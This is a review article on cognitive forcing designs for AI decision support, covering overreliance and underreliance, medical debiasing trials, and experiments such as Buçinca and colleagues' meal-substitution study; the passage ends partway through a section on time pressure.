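# Cognitive forcing in AI assistance: effects on overreliance, effort and user preference

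## What cognitive forcing is and where it came from

Cognitive forcing is a family of design techniques that make people think about a problem before they accept a computer's answer to it. These techniques add a step to the interface at the moment of decision, such as requiring users to give their own answer, wait half a minute, or request advice before they see it. Medical educators developed the idea to reduce mistakes in diagnosis. Researchers who study how people work with artificial intelligence (AI) adopted it because people often follow an AI system's advice when it is wrong.

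In a hypothetical case of overreliance, a woman wants to cut the carbohydrates in a dinner of steak, rice and green beans. On her own, she would take out the rice. But she photographs the plate with an app that misidentifies the rice as cauliflower, so it suggests replacing the beans with spinach and shows the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. She accepts the suggestion, although she knows that rice is starchy. The figures may be correct, but the rice is still on the plate. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, used a very similar task for the first controlled comparison of forcing designs.

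### Overreliance and underreliance

Overreliance means accepting an AI's advice when it is wrong. Researchers usually measure it as the share of wrong suggestions that people follow. Underreliance is the opposite mistake, rejecting the AI's advice when it is right.

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Good use of advice | Underreliance |
| AI is wrong | Overreliance | Good rejection |

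A design can lower overreliance simply by making people suspicious of everything the AI suggests. Suppose an AI gives 100 suggestions, 80 of them right and 20 wrong. With the usual interface, users accept 76 of the right ones and 14 of the wrong ones, so overreliance is 70 per cent and underreliance is 5 per cent. With a new design that makes them warier, they accept only 7 of the wrong suggestions, but also only 60 of the right ones. Overreliance has halved to 35 per cent, but underreliance has risen to 25 per cent. The design would look like a success if judged on overreliance alone, yet users correctly accepted or rejected 82 suggestions before the change and only 73 after it.

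How the sum comes out depends on how good the AI is. If the AI is right with probability *p*, and a design lowers overreliance by *a* while raising underreliance by *b*, the share of suggestions that users handle well changes by (1 − *p*)*a* − *pb*. For an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time, one percentage point of added underreliance cancels four points of reduced overreliance. For an AI that is right half the time, they cancel one for one. The same change in behaviour can therefore help in an experiment where the AI is often wrong and do harm in a workplace where it seldom is. (This counts both mistakes as equally costly. If following bad advice could kill a patient and ignoring good advice means one more blood test, the weights are different.)

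Rejecting bad advice doesn't guarantee a good answer either. The woman with the app could reject its advice about the spinach and still make a mistake by taking out the steak. So experimenters need to measure the accuracy of the final decision as well as both kinds of reliance.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people could tell an AI's good advice from its bad advice and act on the difference. The experimenters tried many kinds of interventions to improve this. Raees and Papangelis counted a positive effect in seven studies, a negative effect in five and no explicit effect in six.

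### Why explanations often failed to help

For some years the favoured remedy was to explain the AI's suggestions. The usual kind of explainable AI, which can also be called an immediate-advice design, immediately shows the user a suggestion with the reasons for it. Designers expected users to read the reasons, notice when they were bad and reject the suggestion. The app in the dinner case could have listed the ingredients it recognised, and a user who read the list would have seen that it included cauliflower instead of rice.

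Buçinca and colleagues write that when an AI's suggestion is wrong, people who also get an explanation still decide worse on average than people with no AI. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) describes a study of expert board-game players with an AI assistant. Many of the players did not really engage with its recommendations, and they typically ignored the explanations too. In other experiments, participants who did read the explanations became overconfident, even when the explanations contained no useful information. Miller also cites a few experiments in which explanations helped.

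According to dual-process theory, people make judgments either quickly and automatically, using rules of thumb called heuristics, or through slow, deliberate analysis. These two ways of thinking are often called System 1 and System 2. People use System 1 by default because it takes little effort and is usually good enough, but it also leads to predictable errors called cognitive biases.

Checking an explanation takes time, and Buçinca and colleagues proposed that people rarely do it for each suggestion and instead form a general opinion of how competent the AI is, then follow or ignore it accordingly. An explanation may even raise that opinion, because a system that gives reasons seems more competent. If this proposal is right, designers need to get users to examine explanations, because a better explanation will not help a user who never examines it. Another account is that people weigh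 the effort of checking against the expected benefit, which would make skipping the explanation a choice rather than a reflex.

Slow thinking is not necessarily better. Miller warns against designs that try to override intuition, citing a study of gastroenterology diagnosis in which doctors' intuition did significantly better than formal hypothesis testing. He argues that experts use intuition to find a few likely options and then examine those. Buçinca and colleagues also accept that quick pattern-matching is a large part of expertise. The practical worry is that a forcing step will interrupt good first thoughts as readily as bad ones.

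### From emergency medicine to the interface

The term comes from emergency medicine. Croskerry (2003), in *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking*, argued that errors of thinking lie behind most diagnostic errors in emergency departments, and that doctors could prevent them by metacognition, or watching and managing their own thinking. A cognitive forcing strategy was a habit doctors would learn for this purpose. Croskerry distinguished universal, generic and specific strategies. The Rheumatologist's *Debiasing Strategies* gives examples of the last two. A generic strategy is a question that fits almost any patient, such as what the second most likely diagnosis is, or which diagnosis the doctor must not miss. A specific strategy applies to one situation. For example, a rapid response team might always order the same heart tests and chest X-ray for any adult with chest pain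 who is getting worse.

Ten years later, Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede (2013), in *Cognitive debiasing 2*, placed these habits in a larger class that they called forcing functions, which vary widely in strength. Removing concentrated potassium solutions from hospital wards makes one fatal mistake nearly impossible there. Other forcing functions are if-then rules, and some are only nudges. Checklists also belong to this class, and Croskerry and colleagues cite impressive results from them: a lasting fall in bloodstream infections from catheters, and fewer deaths and complications after surgery. But those checklists remind staff to carry out steps that everyone already agrees on. Finding the flaw in one's own diagnosis is a different task, so success with catheters is little evidence that checklists would help with it.

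Two of the other techniques are close to what AI researchers later built. One is the time-out, a planned pause like the one surgical teams take in the operating room. In a diagnostic time-out, a doctor stops to reconsider the diagnosis before acting on it. Croskerry and colleagues also mention emergency physicians who don't read the nurse's notes until they have assessed the patient, or who discourage patients from passing on another doctor's diagnosis. With an AI in place of the other doctor, this is the design in which the user answers first. Croskerry and colleagues knew of no published test of this second technique.

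"Cognitive forcing" has two meanings, and the difference matters for reading the evidence. Croskerry's 2003 strategies were meant to be taught. A doctor learns about biases in a course and later, on a busy shift, has to notice when to use what she learned. She may well not notice, because biases mostly work without a person's awareness. Buçinca and colleagues reserve the term "cognitive forcing functions" for steps that take place at the time of the decision, and treat education as a separate approach. A checklist that blocks the screen, for example, does not depend on anyone remembering a course. Buçinca and colleagues add that, in medicine, studies favour intervening at the moment of decision over teaching.

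### What the medical trials found

The support for that claim is thinner than it sounds. Lambe (2018), in *Dual Process Interventions for Diagnostic Reasoning Among Medical Students and Junior Doctors*, gives the fuller version of a systematic review that she and three colleagues published in 2016. It covers 28 studies with 2,732 participants. Only three of those studies tested a cognitive forcing strategy at the time of diagnosis, and all three were small:

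- Attending doctors diagnosed ten written cases that contained a misleading detail. They made significantly fewer errors when they had to set the leading detail aside and diagnose the case again. A warning to beware of misleading details had no effect.
- Residents (doctors in specialist training) who had to consider alternative diagnoses became more accurate, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. There were 31 of them.
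- Thirty-two first-year residents looked at slides of common skin diseases. Arguing for alternative diagnoses made no significant difference compared with going by first impressions.

Lambe found more consistent results for a related method, guided reflection, in which the doctor works through a fixed series of tasks: propose diagnoses, gather the evidence on each, and rank them. All five studies found some benefit, though the pooled effect was small, at 0.365 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.175 to 0.554). Four of the five came from heavily overlapping research teams. In Lambe's own test with senior medical students, guided reflection had little effect on accuracy, and the students seldom changed their minds. Results were weaker still for instructions to use a particular style of reasoning, with five of seven studies finding no significant difference. Lambe suspects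 that such instructions amount to telling people to think harder.

The best-known negative result is a controlled trial by Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014), *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*. They gave 145 final-year medical students a 90-minute seminar on two biases, while 46 others had the time for private study. The biases were the tendency to stop looking after finding a first diagnosis and the tendency to choose a common disease that comes easily to mind over a rarer one. More than three weeks later, all the students took a computer examination with cases designed to trigger both. On cases with two correct diagnoses, 52 per cent of the trained students and 48 per cent of the others looked for the second. On cases where the right answer was an uncommon disease, 45 per cent of each group found it. Many students also reported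 a second diagnosis where none existed (64 per cent of the trained, 77 per cent of the untrained), so those who kept looking were not obviously distinguishing cases that had a second diagnosis from cases that did not.

Despite its title, this trial tested teaching. Nothing in the examination interrupted the students or made them reconsider, so the result is much stronger evidence against seminars than against interface steps. Sherbino and colleagues did not randomise the students, and their sample was only large enough to reliably detect differences of about 20 percentage points or more. They also suggest that beginners may have little quick intuition to correct, because they still reason their way through each case, and that experts might benefit more. Other trials of training have had better results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised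 trial in which mental health professionals who had learned about biases made fewer errors on written cases, and Ginsburg (2025), in *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, considers the research on such training mixed but mostly favourable.

*A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) tested a tool that did act at the moment of decision, which makes its result harder for designers of forcing interfaces. The study randomised doctors and medical students to solve ten online cases with or without a checklist called SLOW. The checklist asked them whether they were sure, what was lacking, whether the opposite might be true, and what the worst case would be, and they had to complete it before going on. The checklist group got 2.8 cases right on average, against 3.1 in the control group. The confidence interval for the difference ran from about one case worse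 with the checklist to half a case better.

The trial is weak evidence in either direction because it recruited 300 people but ended with only 76 usable participants, when the plan had called for about 168. The checklist group took 1,472 seconds and the control group 1,359, a difference that chance could easily explain. O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether people simply clicked through the prompts, since someone can tick a required box without thinking. The doctors who tried SLOW in separate interviews liked it and felt that it made them more thoughtful.

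*Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (Staal, Hooftman, Gunput and colleagues, 2022) combined 26 studies from across the field and estimated a small average improvement. The idea that AI researchers took from medicine was therefore plausible, but its support was patchy. Specific work on the case (diagnose it again without this detail, list what speaks against your answer) may have done better than warnings and general advice, though with so few studies that is a guess. There is also an important difference between the medical trials and the AI problem. In most of the trials the error began with the doctor's own first impression, which no design can hold back, whereas a designer can decide when a wrong suggestion from an AI appears.

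### The designs used with AI

Most forcing designs for AI advice are variations on that decision about timing, and a few change what the user gets to see:

- In a judgment-first design the user commits to an answer, then sees the AI's and may revise, so that any disagreement makes her wonder why the AI differs.
- Delayed advice appears only after a fixed wait, which leaves the user time to form a view of her own.
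- On-demand advice stays hidden until the user asks for it, in the hope that someone who chose to see an explanation will read it.
- A partial explanation leaves out a piece of the reasoning, and the user has to work out the missing piece and in doing so test whether the conclusion follows.
- A question prompt stands between the user and the accept button, and asks something like "What would make this answer wrong?" so that she looks for a reason against the suggestion.

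Miller would go further and drop the recommendation, leaving users with no suggestion to overrely on. In what he calls evaluative AI, users propose an option and the system gives evidence for and against it, which should prompt them to consider the weak points of their own ideas. He intends this for important, infrequent decisions where the person has time to explore.

Each design may introduce its own bias. In their review of such biases, *Looking For Cognitive Bias In AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, de Brito Duarte and Campos (2024) point out that a user who answers first may become attached to her answer. If the AI agrees, she takes that as confirmation and looks no further; if it disagrees, she tends to keep her answer. A judgment-first design could therefore produce the underreliance in the top right corner of the table above. De Brito Duarte and Campos see a similar risk in delayed advice,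 since the wait gives the user time to settle on an opinion that the AI then merely reinforces.

### Need for cognition

All of these designs give people an opportunity to think, but people differ in how much they welcome it. Psychologists use the term "need for cognition" for how much a person enjoys and seeks out effortful thinking. This trait is fairly stable over a person's life, and it concerns motivation, not ability. In the standard questionnaire, which goes back to work by John Cacioppo and Richard Petty in 1982, people rate how well a series of statements describes them. One item is "I would prefer complex to simple problems." Another, scored in reverse, is "Thinking is not my idea of fun."

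Buçinca and colleagues measured need for cognition because earlier research on software had found that people high in it tend to get more out of complex interface features than people low in it. A forcing design requires more mental effort than the interface it replaces, so it could improve decisions on average while giving the least help to the people least inclined to check the AI.

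## The first controlled comparison of forcing designs

Earlier experimenters had tried some of these steps one at a time. In one experiment, people made better decisions when they answered before seeing the AI's recommendation, and in another, delaying the advice improved results. Buçinca and colleagues compared three forcing designs with two ordinary interfaces and a no-AI condition in a single experiment. They predicted that forcing would improve people's decisions when the AI was wrong, and therefore overall. The results supported the prediction about cases where the AI was wrong but not the one about overall decisions, though later summaries often mention only the supported prediction.

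### The task and the simulated AI

Each question showed a photograph of a meal. Participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour, making each choice from a menu of about ten items. The first menu listed the main ingredients on the plate and several that were not there, and the second listed ten replacements for whatever the participant had chosen to remove. Someone guessing at random would pick the right ingredient to remove about one time in ten and get both choices right about one time in a hundred.

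The researchers prepared the advice about the photographs themselves instead of using an AI, so that they could control how often it was wrong and in what way. Two of them had already used this method in a study of explanations, *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020). Participants in that study judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of a plate of food. The advice they saw was wrong a quarter of the time, at the same points in the sequence for everyone. In one error, the simulated AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

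For the 2021 experiment the researchers used a database of the flavour molecules in 936 ingredients. If A and B are the sets of molecules in two ingredients, their flavour similarity is

|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

or the number of molecules they share divided by the number that occur in either. For each ingredient on a plate, the researchers took the ten most similar ingredients and ranked them by the harmonic mean of flavour similarity and carbohydrates saved. A harmonic mean is low if either of its parts is low. A substitute with a similarity of 0.9 and a saving of 0.1 scores only 0.18, while one with 0.5 on both scores 0.5, although the ordinary average is the same. The substitute at the top of this ranking counted as the correct answer to the second choice.

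The AI was right 75 per cent of the time about which ingredient to remove. When it was wrong, it always recommended replacing the ingredient with the second most carbohydrates instead of the one with the most. The researchers had picked meals in which one ingredient had far more carbohydrates than the others, so the second-highest was always a low-carbohydrate food. Anyone who followed the wrong advice therefore left nearly all the carbohydrates in the meal.

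### One misread plate in six conditions

The dinner with the rice mistaken for cauliflower can stand for one of these trials. The simulated AI offers four substitutes for the green beans, with spinach at the top, and gives the carbohydrate saving and flavour similarity of each. What a participant sees, and when, depends on her condition:

- **No AI.** She gets the photograph and the two menus.
- **Explanation.** The recognised ingredients and the four substitutes appear together with the photograph.
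- **Uncertainty.** This is the same, except that when the AI is unsure of its suggestion, a line of text gives its confidence as a percentage.
- **On demand.** She gets the photograph, the menus and a button marked "See AI's suggestion". If she never clicks it, she never sees the advice about the beans.
- **Update.** She makes both choices alone, then sees the advice and may change her answer. This is the judgment-first design.
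- **Wait.** For 30 seconds she sees only a message that the AI is processing the image. Then the advice appears.

If she removes the beans, she has overrelied. If she removes the steak, Buçinca and colleagues count this separately as human error.

The main analysis compared the pooled explanation and uncertainty conditions, in which advice appeared immediately, with the pooled on-demand, update and wait conditions.

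### Participants and procedure

Buçinca and colleagues recruited 260 adults in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small tasks. Each person answered 26 questions in two blocks of 13, with a different interface in each block. In each block, the first question was for practice, and three of the other twelve came with wrong advice. The session took 15 minutes on average and paid $2.50, and the best performer in each of three batches earned another $3.

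The analysis covers 199 of the 260 participants. The researchers dropped 49 people who, in more than 55 per cent of the questions, had tried to remove an ingredient that was not on the plate. Those people's accuracy turned out to be zero. The researchers dropped 12 more who had seen only exploratory designs. They tested nine conditions but left three out of the paper. Researchers often make exclusions like these, but either one could have affected the comparison. One interface may have produced more careless answers than another, or one of the unreported designs may have been a forcing step that didn't work.

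### Results when the AI was wrong

| | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI wrong, first choice** | | | |
| Removed the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the AI's ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Removed another wrong ingredient | – | 27% | 26% |
| **AI wrong, both choices** | | | |
| Both right | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Followed the AI on both | – | 30% | 26% |
| **All trials** | | | |
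| Removed the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Both choices right | 17% | 35% | 33% |

On the first choice, forcing reduced overreliance from 64 to 48 per cent and raised the share of people who removed the right ingredient from 8 to 27 per cent. Both changes were statistically significant. Other mistakes were about as common with forcing as without it, so forcing did not simply replace one kind of error with another.

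Even with forcing, people removed the right ingredient only 27 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for people with no AI on the same questions. Wrong advice therefore lowered this rate by 41 percentage points with the usual interface and 22 with forcing, so people would still have done better without the AI when it misread a plate. Carbohydrate reduction followed the same pattern. On these trials people cut carbohydrates by 24 per cent with no AI, 3 per cent with immediate advice and 11 per cent with forcing.

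The evidence is weaker on the stricter measure, which requires both choices. The share of people who got both right rose significantly, from 3 to 9 per cent, but overreliance fell only from 30 to 26 per cent, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The two measures of overreliance differ because many people followed only part of the AI's advice. With immediate advice, 64 per cent removed the ingredient that the AI had singled out, but only 30 per cent also chose its replacement. In the example, the other 34 per cent removed the beans but replaced them with something other than spinach. Under the stricter measure, their mistake counts as their own, even though the AI had misled them about the rice. With forcing, this group shrank to about 22 per cent. So most of the fall in overreliance was among people who accepted the AI's choice of ingredient to remove but not its replacement.

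The first choice is the better measure of whether people noticed the AI's mistake, because the mistake was about which ingredient to remove. The stricter measure also depends on a formula, so a participant who preferred the second-ranked substitute because she liked the taste got the question wrong. Still, forcing significantly reduced overreliance on only one of the two measures. The abstract of Bucinca's doctoral dissertation, *Worker-Centric AI for Decision Support* (2025), restates the finding without that qualification.

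### Whether one forcing design beat the others

The on-demand, update and wait conditions did not differ significantly from one another on any performance measure, but the experiment was too small to show that they work equally well. The comparison of immediate advice with forcing rests on 663 decisions made after wrong advice. With three such decisions per block, that is 221 blocks, or about 44 for each of the five AI designs if they were evenly spread. Judging from the standard errors in the paper, a difference in overreliance between two forcing designs would have had to be roughly 15 percentage points to reach significance, which is nearly as large as the 16-point reduction from forcing as a whole. One forcing design could therefore have been much better than another without the experiment detecting it.

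People in the wait condition always see the advice, while people in the on-demand condition can finish the block without seeing any. Those who never see it can't overrely on it or benefit from it.

### Results over all trials

Once the trials with good advice are included, the advantage of forcing disappears. People removed the right ingredient 56 per cent of the time with immediate advice and 57 per cent with forcing. They got both choices right 35 per cent of the time with immediate advice and 33 per cent with forcing. Neither difference was significant, and Buçinca and colleagues state that the results did not support their second prediction. People did do better with either kind of interface than with no AI.

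Later retellings can blur this. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) summarises the experiment as showing that stricter forcing improved "objective decision quality" at a cost in usability. The improvement was real when the AI was wrong, but the quality of people's decisions across the whole task did not change. (The cost in usability comes from participants' ratings, which are a separate kind of evidence.)

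A participant who accepted every suggestion would have removed the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time, well above what either group managed. Such shortfalls are common. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined more than 100 experimental studies and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses were in decision-making tasks and in cases where the AI alone was better than the person alone, and the meal task fits both descriptions. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that AI agents carry out and update as new studies appear, puts the average shortfall at 0.35 standard deviations.

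Overreliance can fall while accuracy stays the same because the two are only loosely connected, as *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows. Accuracy depends on which advice a user rejects, as well as how much. Suppose an AI answers seven of ten yes-or-no questions correctly and a user accepts seven of its answers. If she accepts the seven correct ones, she scores 100 per cent. If she accepts all three wrong answers and only four of the correct ones, she scores 40 per cent. The paper also reanalyses an experiment in which people classified everyday images. Those who judged the images before seeing the AI's answer followed the AI less often and were also less accurate.

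### A rough reconstruction for the trials where the AI was right

The tables in the 2021 paper give results for all trials and for trials with wrong advice, but not for trials with right advice. Simple arithmetic can supply an estimate. A quarter of the trials had wrong advice, so if *C* is the share of people who removed the right ingredient,

*C*(all) = 0.25 × *C*(AI wrong) + 0.75 × *C*(AI right)

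and therefore

*C*(AI right) = [*C*(all) − 0.25 × *C*(AI wrong)] / 0.75.

This gives (0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) / 0.75, or about 72 per cent, for immediate advice and (0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) / 0.75, or about 67 per cent, for forcing. The AI's ingredient was the right one on these trials, so everyone who missed it had either rejected good advice or never looked at it. Underreliance on the first choice was therefore about 28 per cent with immediate advice and about 33 per cent with forcing.

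A typical person answering 100 questions, 25 of them with wrong advice, would get 2 of those 25 and 54 of the other 75 right if she saw the advice immediately. With forcing, she would get about 7 and 50 right, so she would gain five and lose four, and her total would rise only from 56 to 57. On the stricter measure, the same calculation gives a fall from about 46 to 41 per cent when the AI was right, which slightly outweighs the gain when it was wrong.

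This is a rough reconstruction from rounded means. The published means come from a statistical model that adjusts for who took part in which condition, so they may not add up exactly. Rounding alone could put the fall in ingredient detection anywhere from about 3 to 7 points. Sampling error matters more, because the estimate has a standard error of around 4 points, so the true fall could be zero or more than ten. The calculation doesn't prove that forcing made people reject good advice, but it shows how a large gain on the misread plates can fit with no gain overall.

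### What forcing changed in people's thinking

Forcing might have worked simply by leading some people to disregard the AI altogether. As a rough check, suppose that some people in the forcing conditions did this and removed the right ingredient from 49 per cent of the misread plates, like people with no AI, while the rest managed 8 per cent, like people with immediate advice. About 46 per cent of people would have had to disregard the AI to produce the actual 27 per cent. But they would have lost its good advice too. By the reconstruction above, people with no AI found the right ingredient on only about 40 per cent of the plates that the AI read correctly. A mixture of the two groups would then have scored about 57 per cent on those plates, below the estimated 67 per cent for forcing.

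So people probably turned down bad advice more readily than good advice, as the designers intended. The check assumes that the people who disregarded the AI knew no more about food than anyone else. If they knew more, disregard could explain more of the result.

People can reject bad advice more often without examining the AI's reasons. The update condition was supposed to make people curious about why the AI disagreed with them, and Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested whether it did. They reasoned that people who think an explanation through should learn something from it. Their 268 participants judged which of two meals had more of some nutrient. Each nutrition fact, such as avocados being a significant source of fat, came up in three questions: one before any help, one with help and one afterwards. The AI was simulated and always right. In the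 update design, participants answered, saw its recommendation and explanation, and could then revise their answer.

Participants used the advice, and their final answers were right more often than their first ones. But on the later questions they showed no more learning than when they had only been told whether their answer was correct. The explanations could teach, since people did learn when the test itself gave them the same kind of explanation as feedback. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that the update design may have reduced overreliance in 2021 because people reflected on what they already knew and were more likely to follow their own judgment, without carefully combining it with the AI's information.

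The 2021 results are compatible with that. Among people who rejected wrong advice in the forcing conditions, about half removed the right ingredient, close to the 49 per cent who did so with no AI. People could also spot a missed bowl of rice by looking at the photograph, without studying the flavour scores. However, the experiment recorded choices and ratings, so it doesn't show what people were thinking about.

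The study's measure of overreliance has a related gap, because it counts some people as misled who would have removed the beans anyway. Identifying them requires knowing what each person would have answered alone. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes measures that compare people's answers before and after they see the AI's, such as how often they switch from a wrong first answer to the AI's right one. Of the five designs with an AI, only the update condition collected a first answer.

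### How far the result extends

The experiment randomly assigned the interfaces each participant saw, and everyone did the same task with the same simulated AI, so it is good evidence that the interface caused the improvement on misread plates. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge the main limitation, which is that they tested a single decision with nothing important at stake. They have some confidence that the result will generalise, because even experts making critical decisions rely on mental shortcuts. This is a good reason to expect overreliance among experts, but a weaker reason to expect that a button or a 30-second wait will reduce it. *AI Watchdog* (2026), reviewing later experiments, describes the effects of forcing as dependent on context.

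Each participant used a given interface for only 13 questions. Someone who works with a forcing design every day might get into the habit of checking the AI or learn to click through the extra step as quickly as possible, and a quarter of an hour is too short to find out which. Pay also matters, because a fixed fee rewards speed and the wait condition alone added six and a half minutes to a block. A small prize for the best performer in a large batch is only a modest reason to think hard. Doctors or loan officers have more to lose from a mistake but may also have less time.

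The staged errors may have been unusually favourable to forcing because they were frequent and an ordinary person could catch them by looking at the plate. People with no AI did better on the plates that the AI misread (49 per cent) than on the others (about 40 per cent, by the reconstruction), so the AI tended to fail where people's own judgment was most useful. When a blurred image or a rare disease makes a case hard for an AI, the case will often be hard for the person too, and an extra half-minute to think may not improve the answer.

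## Experiments that vary when and how much advice is shown

Each of the three forcing designs in the 2021 experiment changed several things at once. People who answer before seeing the advice also spend longer on the question and look at it twice. A 30-second wait gives people time to think, but may also lead them to decide that the AI is slow. Other researchers have varied these elements in smaller combinations. Most of their experiments date from 2019 to 2022 and used simple statistical models or pre-written advice, so they show how people treated an earlier kind of AI. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have revisited the same questions, and two of the answers are now less encouraging for designers.

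### Judging before seeing the advice

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested the judgment-first design two years before the meal experiment. They built two models from real records. One estimated the chance that a defendant released before trial would be rearrested or miss the court date, and the other estimated the chance that a borrower would default on a loan. They recruited 1,156 participants online for the defendant task and 732 for the loan task. Each participant read profiles of 40 people and estimated each person's risk from 0 to 100 per cent, in steps of ten.

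Some participants never saw the model's estimate and others saw it together with the profile. In the judgment-first condition, they gave their own estimate, then saw the model's and answered again. Green and Chen scored each answer as

1 − (prediction − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the bad event happened and 0 if it did not. A prediction of 50 per cent earns 0.75 either way, so most averages fall in a narrow band.

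| | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Model's estimate shown at once | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Judgment first: initial answer | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Judgment first: final answer | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

People scored best in both settings when they made their own judgment before seeing the model's estimate. For defendants, this closed 60 per cent of the gap between unaided people and the model, compared with 46 per cent when the estimate appeared at once. For loans, it closed 82 per cent, compared with 68 per cent. These differences were statistically significant but small relative to the spread of individual scores (0.03 and 0.05 standard deviations).

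Participants' initial answers, given before they saw the model's estimate for that case, already showed about two thirds of the advantage over unaided people for defendants and three quarters for loans, by the figures in the table. Green and Chen think that the model's estimates on earlier cases had trained people to predict better. That seems to conflict with the later experiment by Gajos and Mamykina, in which a judgment-first design taught people nothing about nutrition, but the two tasks may require different kinds of learning. About a third of the defendants and a quarter of the borrowers had bad outcomes, so a participant could improve by noticing that the model rarely gave very high risks. Learning that avocados are fatty requires reading the explanation. This account is a guess, though another of Green and Chen's conditions fits it. When participants learned the true outcome after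 every case, which was always a yes or a no, they shifted towards predictions of 0 and 100 per cent and their scores dropped.

Judging first did not help people tell the model's good estimates from its bad ones. In both settings, the weight that participants in this condition gave an estimate had no significant relation to its accuracy. Average scores were higher in conditions where participants more often gave exactly the model's figure. This is evidence that people who answer first make better use of a decent model, but not that they are better at resisting a wrong one.

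Participants also used the model differently for black and white defendants. When the model's estimate was higher than the unaided average, people who saw it at once moved halfway towards it for black defendants but only about an eighth of the way for white ones. When participants made their own judgment first, the gap between these fractions shrank from 0.38 to 0.07. Part of this fall may come from how Green and Chen measured it, because they compared judgment-first participants with their own initial answers, which could already contain a bias, and everyone else with the unaided average. Their other measure avoids this problem because it uses only the distance between final answers and the model's estimate. On that measure, the racial gap fell from 2.3 percentage points to 0.6.

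### AI advice as a hypothesis cue

In *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, Pham, Illingworth-Vera and Thomas (2026) propose a reason other than trust why the order might matter. People judge an answer by comparing it with whatever alternatives come to mind, and they can keep only a few in mind at once, fewer still under time pressure. An early suggestion from an AI makes one possibility prominent before people have thought of others. For example, a doctor who reads "heart attack" on the screen before examining a patient with chest pain may never think of a torn aorta, and so accept the diagnosis without comparing it with anything. An observer would attribute this to excessive trust in the AI, although the doctor might have rejected the diagnosis if she had thought of an alternative.

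The hypothesis-cue account differs from anchoring, in which a person starts from the first answer they see, here the AI's, and adjusts too little. On the hypothesis-cue account, the person has no other answer in mind to move toward. More time should help someone who is anchored, but someone with only one possibility in mind may spend the extra time collecting support for it. That person would need to come up with an alternative, and Pham and colleagues recommend that users write down an independent judgment and at least one plausible alternative before they see the advice.

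The account leads to testable predictions. Two people who trust an AI equally should rely on it differently if they have different alternatives in mind. An explanation that only supports the AI's answer should reduce the range of alternatives people consider, most of all when it comes early. An explanation that compares the answer with alternatives should lead people to consider more of them, while a confidence percentage alone may not help much, because it doesn't tell the user what else to consider. Miller is more sceptical about comparisons. In his view, the usual contrastive explanation, which sets out why the AI chose one option over another, still supports the AI's choice and never gives reasons why the other option might be right. The disagreement is therefore partly about what the comparison contains.

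Pham and colleagues report no new data, and the older experiments are poor tests of their idea. The meal task listed about ten ingredients on a menu, and Green and Chen's participants saw every possible answer on a scale, so nobody had to recall alternatives from memory. The account is more useful for open-ended questions such as a diagnosis. To test it, experimenters would have to record which possibilities people considered as well as which one they chose.

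### Waiting for the advice

A delay before the advice gives people time to form a view, but it also changes how they see the AI. *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (Park, 2020) reports experiments on the algorithm's speed, which Park and colleagues first published in 2019. Participants did simple visual recognition tasks, online or in person, with an algorithm that responded either quickly or slowly. When it was slow, they followed good algorithms more and bad algorithms somewhat less. In interviews, people said they used the wait to think about the task and to compare their own way of estimating with the algorithm's.

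Designers would want this pattern, since a delay that only made people suspicious would have reduced their use of good algorithms too. The effect on bad algorithms, which is the one that matters for overreliance, was weaker than the effect on good ones.

*Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports a less encouraging result from seven studies with 1,928 people. Participants judged an algorithm's predictions to be less accurate when they took longer to arrive, and were less willing to rely on them. They judged slow predictions from humans to be more accurate. If a delay only made people trust the algorithm less, it would lower overreliance but raise underreliance. Park's results suggest that a delay can do more, at least when people have a problem to work on while they wait. The reason given for the wait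 may also matter. The message in the 2021 experiment attributed the wait to the AI's processing, which encourages the judgment that Efendić and colleagues describe. A message telling users to take 30 seconds to form their own view might avoid this.

### More time with the advice in view

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, varied how much time participants had to decide. Participants saw the AI's answer from the start, so any benefit had to come from thinking after they had seen this anchor. They predicted whether a student would pass or fail a class from ten facts, such as absences and past failures. Beforehand, they practised on 15 cases and heard that the AI was 85 per cent accurate.

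In the first experiment, 47 people judged 36 students, with 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each. The researchers reversed the AI's answer in eight cases of medium difficulty that it had got right. Participants disagreed with these wrong answers 48 per cent of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67 per cent of the time when they had 25. Each extra second increased disagreement by an estimated one percentage point or so (95 per cent confidence interval 0.1 to 1.8). On the other 28 cases, participants disagreed about 10 per cent of the time, however long they had.

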